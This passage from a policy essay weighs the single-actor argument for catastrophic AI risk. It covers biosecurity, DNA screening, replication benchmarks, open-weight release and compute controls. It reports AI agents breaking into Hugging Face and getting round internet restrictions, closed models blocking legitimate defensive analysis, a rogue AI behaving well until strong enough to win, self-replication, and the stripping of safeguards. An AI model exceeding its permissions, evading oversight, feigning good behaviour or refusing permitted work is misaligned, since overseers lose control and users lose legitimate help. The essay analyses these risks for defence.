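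If the other 31 had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spot bad advice may also be better at laboratory work. But choosing the DNA is a purely computational step, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes they identified. The trial's reassuring result may therefore be out of date.

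A rogue AI may also need less human help with physical work in future. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, includes a real experiment in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. That is one of many steps, and a fairly routine one. A rogue AI without a robot would have to recruit people, and Bengio suggests organised criminals might do well-paid jobs without knowing their client was an AI.

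Nobody has yet published a randomized laboratory trial with 2026 models or with trained biologists. The AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and experts scored the plans on 14 points. As Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges, this did not test whether the plans would work in practice, and the company's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. The participants in Hong's trial, however, received a working laboratory and a list of available materials. A real attacker would have to obtain all of that without arousing suspicion.

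### Screening DNA orders

Many attackers would also need to buy DNA. Companies that make it to order can compare each request with the genomes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This defence is especially attractive because it works whichever AI model the attacker used and does not require anyone to control AI.

In practice, screening has had large gaps. In a 2024 test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Screening was largely voluntary at the time, so an attacker turned away by a careful company could try others and needed only one to ship the order.

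AI can also help attackers get around the screening and help defenders repair it. A Microsoft-led team reported in 2025 that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their DNA. The team told the suppliers before it published, and the improved software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The optimists expect defence to go this way. The fix worked because the people who found the weakness wanted to repair it, and because the software was easier to update than hospital computers or human immune systems.

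RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to develop weapons, and recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of ingredients and detection of misuse. Governments have started to pay for some of this. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

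### Copies that pay rent

People can switch off a rogue AI that runs on one server, but they may never get rid of one that copies itself faster than they delete the copies. Bengio lists self-replication among the reasons unplugging a rogue AI might not work, along with the speed of its rise, people's failure to notice it, and their dependence on the services it provides.

In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into parts: getting money and compute, stealing the model's weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with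 setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of replication. It later reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

These tests measure the parts separately, in simplified settings. They don't show whether a model could combine them while cloud companies and the police tried to stop it, the ability that matters for premise 4. They also don't measure whether any model would try.

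Replication also costs money. A model the size of Qwen3-235B needs about four high-end chips, which at $2 an hour each come to $70,000 a year. Each copy has to earn or steal more than that, or the number of copies will shrink. An AI that can do skilled office work might manage this easily, since one set of chips can handle many jobs at once. But it would face competition from legal copies of equally good models, which can use bank accounts and operate openly, and that competition would lower its earnings.

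The objection that good AIs could stop a rogue one is strongest on the question of compute. Many advanced chips are in data centres whose owners can cut off a customer, so a rogue AI would probably start with a tiny share of the world's compute. It would have trouble gaining a majority without somebody noticing. But it might not need a majority if a few hundred copies were enough to design one pathogen.

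### Making society harder to break

Several writers accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and want to put most of the effort into defence. Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), argue that controlling what AI systems can do or who can use them becomes less feasible as more people are able to develop them. They group the alternatives by the stage at which each interrupts a harm. For an engineered pathogen, screening DNA orders makes the attempt less likely, clean indoor air makes a release less likely to infect people, and vaccines limit the damage once people are ill.

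Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defensive. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as air filtering, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. These protect everyone without anyone having to decide who the good people are and, unlike restrictions on AI, they don't concentrate power. Clean air would be worth having even if no rogue AI ever appeared. But in a 2025 follow-up he worried that defence might not be ready in time, and suggested having the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two as a last resort.

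The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident in defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because each of those few then becomes a single point of failure. They prefer to put protections where the harm happens. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter can check the link that comes with it. Their argument is convincing for fraud and most hacking. But it depends on their view that AI will change the world over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. Bengio most fears a sudden jump in capability that would leave institutions no time to do so.

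All three proposals reduce s for many threats at once, whether the actor is malicious or careless, and none of them requires a worldwide agreement. But they can't guarantee a very low s against an attacker nobody has met before. In the example with a million actors who each have a one-in-a-million chance, defences that stop nine rogue AIs out of ten reduce the yearly risk from 63% to about 10%, which is a huge improvement but still more risk than anyone would choose to live with.

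### Whether small failures would come first

People usually learn to defend themselves by failing. Aircraft became safe because investigators studied crashes, and software companies fix flaws that hackers have used. If weak rogue AIs appear first, society might improve its defences fast enough to stay ahead of stronger ones.

How well learning from failures works depends on how often a failure is too big to learn from. Suppose it takes ten failures to find and fix the important weaknesses. The chance of getting through all ten without a catastrophe is 90% if one failure in 100 is catastrophic, and 35% if one in ten is. The harm from a pathogen that spreads between people varies much more than the harm from a plane crash, so past success with aircraft is only moderately encouraging.

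Developers also have to act on warnings. OpenAI temporarily stopped some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, but in September one of its agents got around internet restrictions anyway. One could read this as a failure to learn, or as a second warning that did little harm and prompted a much broader pause. A rogue AI with any strategic sense would behave well until it was strong enough to win, to avoid giving any warning.

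The usual answer to uncertainty is to have several layers of defence, so that an attack that gets through one still has to get through the others. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes this "Swiss cheese" strategy as the most promising approach, but also finds that a rogue AI could defeat the whole framework by winning in one area that is enough for a takeover. Layers help less than they seem to if they share a weakness. Three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time all fail at once 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of a shared weakness that defeats all three, the chance that they all fail rises to 5.1%, about fifty times as high.

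Defences run by AI could easily share a weakness. If the mail filters, the network monitors and the DNA screening all run on versions of the same two or three models, a trick that fools one defence may fool the others. A rogue AI copied from one of those models would have an unusual advantage in finding such a trick. Using a variety of models would help, and so would defences without AI, such as air filters.

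### Bengio's Plan B

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, does not expect regulation to be enough. Some countries will have weak rules or none, companies and armies will cut corners to compete, criminals will ignore the law, and the rules may arrive too late. He thinks good regulation could reduce the risk considerably, but writes that the stakes are so high that "humanity needs a Plan B". He thereby concedes that a single actor will sometimes satisfy premises 1 to 3, however good the law is.

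His plan is for a group of democracies to fund a network of independent, nonprofit laboratories whose sole mission is to defend humanity against rogue AIs. They would build AI systems smarter than the rogue ones, because only such systems could be expected to cope with an enemy smarter than people. The laboratories would share their discoveries with each other but keep many of them secret from everyone else. He assumes that rogue AIs will mostly come from published research, so secrecy would keep the defenders ahead. It would also stop an AI that can read the whole internet from studying their methods. The network's rules would forbid members from using the technology for military or economic dominance.

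Bengio wants several laboratories in several countries so that there is no single point of failure. If one of them accidentally created a rogue AI, the others would have systems at least as capable to counter it. He is relying on a version of LeCun's argument, except that a few carefully governed institutions, rather than everybody, hold the good AIs.

The plan increases the chance of a terrible mistake. Under the N-actor formula, ten laboratories at the frontier are nearly ten times as likely as one to make such a mistake, as long as each laboratory's chance is small. The added risk is justified only if the other nine could contain the result, and they might not be able to contain a fast attack with a pathogen. The network would also have to keep up with companies that have far more money, and each member would hold secrets that thieves would want to steal.

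The hardest requirement is that the defensive AI be safe, which Bengio concedes nobody knows how to guarantee. His later work mostly tries to solve this problem. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that, like his earlier oracle, has no goals of its own. It could monitor AI agents and block their dangerous actions. This guardrail protects people only from systems whose owners install it. Someone who wants to build a rogue AI would leave it out, so the Scientist AI could help against that person only indirectly, by finding software flaws or designing vaccines before the rogue system does its damage.

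## What the argument implies for open-weight models

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can decide whether to use guardrails such as Bengio's Scientist AI. People who accept the single-actor argument therefore worry more about open-weight models than about hosted chatbots, but some of them conclude more than the argument supports.

### What changes when the weights are public

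A company that hosts its own model can correct a bad release by closing accounts, adding filters or taking the model offline. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of this to other people's copies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies kept circulating.

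Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report on Chinese AI written with the House select committee on China, estimates that doing this to a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Most people don't have to pay even that, because others have already done the work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models from which someone has deliberately removed every safeguard, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025.

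Some users weaken a model's safeguards by accident, so publishing its weights creates a risk from careless users as well as malicious ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), an earlier report by the same three researchers, cites a study in which ordinary fine-tuning damaged a model's safety training, often in ways that standard tests missed.

The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance in which Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledge that a provider's own safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. A licence can forbid some uses, but it is hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for the Chinese military.

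For a published model, N in the N-actor formula is therefore the number of people who own or can rent suitable hardware. This number grows as chips get cheaper, and the same model can become more dangerous as people find better ways to fine-tune it or turn it into an agent. Bengio points out that nobody can repair a published system when a weakness is discovered. A publisher has to judge what anyone might do with the model over several years, which is much harder than testing what it does on the day of release.

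Jailbreaks and theft make closed models leaky too, but a host can at least respond to a jailbreak.

### A danger level, not openness itself

The single-actor argument applies only to models capable enough to help one user cause a catastrophe. If a model is too weak to help anyone do that, it doesn't create that risk even if a million people have it, so the argument gives no reason to oppose publishing its weights.

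Bengio wrote in 2024 that open release was "plausibly" doing more good than harm to safety at that time, because it let academics do safety research and the systems did not yet seem powerful enough to be catastrophic. He expected the answer to change as capabilities grew. He argued that openness has served science very well, but that few people would want to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus.

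Open-weight models have already helped defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* recounts that the staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own servers.

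A model far below the danger level can still do a lot of harm. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. Such attacks are a good reason to take open-weight models seriously, but banks recover from them. The single-actor argument doesn't answer whether cheaper software for everyone is worth more breaches like these, which is an ordinary matter of weighing benefits against harms.

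Nobody knows exactly where the danger level is, and it depends on defences as well as on the model. If hospitals and power companies installed fixes within a day, a model would have to be much better at hacking to cause a disaster. The level is probably lower in biology, where defenders need months to produce a vaccine. Bengio thinks elected governments should set the limit, since company executives have no mandate to take such a risk for everyone else.

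### The marginal-risk test

Most decisions about publication concern models that are clearly useful and somewhat dangerous. For these, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. An analyst using their test:

1. names a specific threat;
2. estimates the risk from that threat without open models;
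3. lists the defences that already exist;
4. looks for evidence of how much open models add;
5. asks how easily defenders could deal with the addition;
6. states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) found that open models added little risk at the time in the automated search for software flaws. For fake sexual images of real people, the added risk was considerable and good defences were hard to find. The paper also found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out steps needed to assess the added risk. For example, a study might show that a model gives out dangerous facts but not check whether a search engine does too.

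Suppose that in October 2026 an American company wants to publish a model that is several months behind the best closed models at hacking and about as good as the newest model from Z.ai (Zhipu). The House committee reports that in September an American developer found Z.ai's model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks without help. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview was considered too dangerous for general release. The committee's report calls for some caution because the committee wants to reduce American use of Chinese models and doesn't name the developer, but the five-month gap is consistent with AISI's finding that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyberattacks.

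The threat here is criminals who attack companies that are slow to install fixes. They can already download the Chinese model, and the companies' defences are the same against both models. So the American release adds only attacks by people who would use it but not the Chinese one, perhaps because it runs on cheaper hardware. If criminals carry out 100 serious break-ins a year with the Chinese model, an American equivalent might add five. It would also give defenders a model they may trust more. On these numbers, the American developer has a good case for releasing its model.

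But the answer depends on which company publishes first. If the American company had published before Z.ai, its release would have added about 100 break-ins a year, and Z.ai's would have added five. Together the releases add 105, but whichever company goes second can truthfully say it is responsible for only five. If Z.ai's model were still four months away, the American release would add about 33 break-ins in that time and give defenders four months less to prepare.

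Open-weight models can therefore add a great deal of risk as a group, even though hardly any single release does. Small additions also accumulate. If each new model raises the number of break-ins by 5%, every one might pass the test, but the number will have doubled after fifteen releases.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues for judging the risk from Chinese systems by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. This approach is better when models are near the level at which they become too dangerous to publish, because a model that trails the frontier by a year is still too dangerous if the frontier passed that level two years ago.

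Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that cannot influence its rivals, because the company controls only its own release. A government that could make rules for every publisher should compare a world with the rules to a world without them, so it should count all 105 break-ins.

### One publisher is enough

The single-actor argument also applies to publishers, since a malicious user needs only one of them. Suppose that eight companies can each build a model above the danger level, and that each has a 20% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one will publish is 83%. If one of the eight commits to never publishing, that chance only falls to 79%. If all eight accept a rule that reduces each company's chance to 5%, the overall chance falls to 34%.

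The unilateralist's curse increases the risk, because the company that most underestimates a model's dangers is the most likely to publish it. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

People who want more models published often use the same reasoning. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules against open-weight models would give other countries the lead in them. This is a fair point about one country acting alone, but if every country reasons this way, publication becomes certain, and each government can cite the others as proof that it had no choice.

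One country's restraint still gains some time when its companies are ahead, as in the example where Z.ai is four months behind. Open-weight models also have far fewer publishers than users. The leading publishers are mostly Chinese companies, so their decisions are far from independent, and a change of policy in Beijing could stop most of them at once.

That change has not happened so far. Webster (2026) notes that observers have predicted a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, yet the releases have continued. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness". The House committee reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models but apparently has not decided to do so. An agreement between two governments would be hard to reach, but much easier than getting everyone with a graphics card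 to behave well.

### Safeguards built into the weights

Developers would not have to choose between openness and safety if a model stayed harmless however people altered it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the most promising attempt to build such a model. They removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training so that the model never learned the material, instead of teaching a finished model to refuse questions about it.

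The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1% and caused no noticeable loss of ability in other subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards.

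Filtering has a serious limit. O'Brien and colleagues themselves found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. Filtering is therefore a better defence against a chatbot that answers from memory than against an AI agent with internet access, which is what Bengio has in mind. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering would be harder to apply to hacking, because a model that lacks knowledge of software flaws would be bad at programming. A lack of biological knowledge also does not stop an autonomous system from pursuing harmful goals by other means.

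Another approach is to train the model to resist tampering. During training, the developer simulates attempts to fine-tune the safeguards away and adjusts the model until they fail. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. But later that year Qi and colleagues, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat this method. A safeguard against tampering has to work against every procedure anyone might try, including those not yet invented. Özcan and colleagues add that critics have found that models lose useful abilities under some of these methods, but still think it is far too early to give up on them.

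OpenAI assumed that users would remove such safeguards from gpt-oss, and tested how much damage the model could do without them. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published on the day of the release, researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on security exercises in which it had to break into a test system. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level the company classes as "High" risk. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

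This test is much better than asking the finished model to misbehave and counting its refusals, and it is about as close as a company can get to measuring marginal risk before publication. But OpenAI could only test the methods of 2025, while people will be able to fine-tune gpt-oss with the methods of 2030. Comparing each new model with existing open-weight models also allows each publisher to release a slightly riskier model than the last one. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI set the standard and judged itself against it without outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation, so even a perfect test of gpt-oss could only have settled whether OpenAI should publish it.

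### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and reports suggested that some American officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the industry's response as a reaction to K3, which came close to the best American models. On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had 235 signatories by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

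OpenAI's decision to sign the letter was a little surprising, because on 22 July Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had presented the two companies as allies who wanted more scrutiny of open-weight models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspected regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules would mainly protect the largest companies from competition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google had joined the letter within days and that Anthropic was the only leading developer that refused.

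The signatories concede most of the first half of the single-actor argument, accepting that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they dispute what follows from this. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models with comparable capabilities to find and fix weaknesses. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

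This is an argument against premise 4, and the Hugging Face case supports it fairly well for hacking. One could reply that defenders need access to strong models, not public weights, since companies could give vetted defenders a version with fewer restrictions. But that access has to be arranged before an attack, and Hugging Face needed help at once. It got that help from a model it could run without asking anyone.

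Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He disagreed with the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using materials that are easy to buy, while a defence could take years to organise. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether open ones pose a greater risk.

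That position is closer to the single-actor argument than either a ban or a right to publish, because it ties the restriction to dangerous capabilities. It also fits Anthropic's commercial interests, since the company sells closed models and a published model is more likely to fail such a test. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which endanger China too.

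American policy in the second half of 2026 mostly concerned other problems. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a plan for the government to test advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan exempted American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan asked developers to voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The exemption made some sense while American open-weight models were well behind, and officials might still review one that made a sudden advance. As a permanent rule it would be backwards, because a developer can repair a closed model after a mistake but must get an open one right before release.

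The administration considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials had not yet imposed any restrictions, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried on 18 November as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Two days later, the chairmen of the two House committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

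These measures may well protect Americans against hidden backdoors or dependence on Chinese suppliers. Developers have chances during training to plant behaviour that buyers would struggle to find. But the measures do almost nothing about premise 2, because a criminal or terrorist will not obey a procurement rule. Amodei makes the same objection to a ban on business use, saying that the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

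Free-market think tanks also argue for openness. The Cato Institute calls it misguided to treat open models as inherently dangerous, and considers a government that favours one kind of model a greater risk to innovation and liberty. It cites the Hugging Face attack too, though it wrongly names Claude as the attacker. Its argument is sound against banning models merely for being open. But it treats open and closed models as products for different customers, and does not address what should happen if a model is so dangerous that one customer could harm everybody.

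The Manhattan Institute does address this by proposing a trade. Leading American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The institute wants to win back users from Chinese open-weight models, which accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It admits that there is only a narrow range in which models are both good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. That range would disappear if Chinese companies published a model above the danger level, because no safe model could then match its capability.

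### Release by tiers

Several proposals replace the choice between open and closed with a series of steps. Özcan and colleagues want stricter conditions for more capable models, and common standards instead of each developer's judgement. In high-stakes fields, only verified users might receive the weights, and only for approved purposes. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) adds that a publisher should consider whether society is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe. The company, which publishes open-weight models, favours releasing them in stages so that defenders can prepare.

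Giving weights to many verified users is risky even if each user is unlikely to leak them. If a thousand people hold the weights of a dangerous model and each has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking them, the chance of a leak within a year is 63%. Bengio's proposal avoids this risk by letting trusted researchers examine a system under technical controls that prevent them from taking a copy.

The most important tiered policy so far came from a company that built its reputation on openness. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing the weights of its future models. It will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Inc. Russia describes the three levels:

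| Level | Capability in a given area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight models | Standard checks |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight models, but below the best closed ones | Further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee; possibly release in stages |
| L3 | At or above the best closed models in at least one area | Proof of a sufficient safety margin |

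If DeepSeek cannot show the margin at L3, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's capabilities. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model online does not cover publishing its weights, and that DeepSeek will test candidates for download with the online service's protections switched off. Both rules are sensible, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without those protections. DeepSeek has not withheld any model under the policy.

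The levels are relative, however, so they have the same flaw as a marginal-risk test that each company applies to itself. L1 means "below the best open-weight models", whatever those can do. If Moonshot or Alibaba published a model above the danger level, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker but still catastrophic one after only the standard checks. The same could happen at L2 if the closed models were further ahead. One careless publisher would relax the rules for DeepSeek and any company that copied its policy. Fixed limits, such as a ban on publishing any model that lets novices complete a particular dangerous task in a controlled trial, would not loosen when another company published a more capable model. But somebody would have to set them, and every company able to build such a model would have to obey.

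## What the argument implies for control of computing power

Compute is the one ingredient of AI that is a physical object, so it can't be downloaded like a published model. People who accept the single-actor argument therefore take a strong interest in controlling it. If governments can limit who holds large numbers of advanced chips, fewer actors will be able to train a dangerous model or run one at scale. This approach doesn't require officials to identify malicious actors in advance, which is very hard.

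### Why chips are easier to control than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this approach in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Bengio is one of the 19 authors. They give four reasons why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one huge building with its own cooling and power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023.

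The owner of a chip can also disconnect other users, and capacity that one person is using isn't available to anyone else. Many people can use the same idea at once, and it is hard to keep others from using it. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption.

Officials can easily measure compute by counting chips and calculating how many operations they perform, but it is much harder to measure how good a company's researchers are.

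Finally, very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres, so rules about these chips need not affect phones and laptops.

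Controlling compute lowers N, the number of actors in the N-actor formula. It has an advantage over a licensing rule that turns away harmless applicants and misses dangerous ones, because a shortage of chips stops both groups. But it does nothing about the companies and states that already have chips, and the developers whose agents broke into other organisations in 2026 had some of the largest supplies in the world.

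### Thresholds and cloud reporting

A compute threshold targets developers who use large amounts of computing power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. At the cloud prices of early 2024, a run that size would have cost at least $100 million, so university laboratories and start-ups were unlikely to cross the threshold. For models trained on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because specialised models need much less compute. AlphaFold 2, for example, took less than 10^23 FLOP.

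President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers who use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model. Such rules constrain large companies that obey the law, including careless ones, but not anyone who trains a smaller model, modifies an existing one or conceals a training run.

Most newcomers would rent chips, so governments could also make cloud companies check who their customers are. Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require this for foreigners who rented enough compute to train a model at the 10^26 threshold. These checks could also catch a thief who had to rent chips to run many copies of a stolen model. They would miss anyone who owned the chips, and a customer could avoid attention by renting a little from each of several companies.

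American export law has long left a gap for rented computing power. According to a June 2026 essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the Commerce Department classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, so a company that could not buy a chip might still be able to rent one. The gap matters because Chinese developers depend on foreign cloud compute, as the House Select Committee on China reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes growing interest in Congress in restricting this access, and the American Action Forum wrote in July that controls had begun to cover remote cloud services.

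### Export controls on chips

Export controls are a crude way to reduce the number of dangerous actors because they sort actors by country. They can stop a Chinese company from buying the best chips, but not a careless American company or a terrorist in a country that can buy chips freely. They are relevant to the single-actor argument mainly because most of the leading publishers of open-weight models are Chinese, so a shortage of chips in China could delay the model that makes a dangerous capability available to everyone.

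American policy on chip sales to China changed direction during 2026. In January, the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there under licence. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December Nvidia had stopped selling the chip in China, and that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Together, these bills would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and require exported chips to have a way to show their location. They were not yet law in early December, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

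Smuggling weakens export controls on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys export law, and Nvidia says the authorities have found only insignificant diversion of chips.

China could also make more of its own chips. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China's several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, can almost certainly produce millions of high-end AI chips in 2026. The House Select Committee, however, says that China still can't make frontier chips at the scale or quality it needs. But a buyer who can't get the best chips can use more of the inferior ones. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying chips to China gives it a stronger reason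 to build a separate supply chain, which would eventually end the supply-chain concentration that makes controls possible.

### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act would allow several ways to check that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, including inspections, company declarations and "pings", in which the chip signals its location when it connects. One proposed design measures how long the chip takes to respond to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

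In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm it.

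Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found two weaknesses in the version a House committee passed in March. First, the Commerce Department could rely on inspections alone, and the bill calls for "periodic" ones, which might give a smuggler time to move the chips before the inspectors arrive. Second, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the first point is a good one, because predictable inspections are easy to cheat.

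Even a perfect location check shows only where a chip is, not what it is computing, and it can't switch off a smuggled chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

In 2024 Bengio described a still more ambitious idea, chips that their owners couldn't hide and that would run only code approved by an authority all sides had chosen. Sastry and colleagues discuss related ideas, such as requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run, or limiting how fast chips can exchange data so that nobody can join thousands of them into one cluster. In principle these mechanisms would reach every owner of a new chip, including companies and governments that ignore the law. They would not cover older chips or chips from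 manufacturers that left them out. A remote off switch would also attract hackers. Bengio wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to verify an AI treaty, and in late 2026 these mechanisms are still proposals.

### Cheap capabilities slip under the threshold

Control of compute works only while a dangerous capability is expensive to develop, and the single-actor argument depends on the capability becoming cheap (premise 2). If that premise is right, chips will eventually stop being a bottleneck, but if they remain one, far fewer actors will be able to train a dangerous model than the premise implies.

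Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the law covers every run of that size or larger. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP and fall outside the law. The table shows how far regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering that capability, at two of the rates researchers have estimated. The chip counts are for Nvidia H100s, as in the earlier cost example.

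| Threshold needed (FLOP) | Years later, at 3x a year | Years later, at 10x a year | Chips needed for a one-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 10^24 | 4.2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 10^22 | 8.4 | 4 | 10 |
| 10^21 | 10.5 | 5 | 1 |

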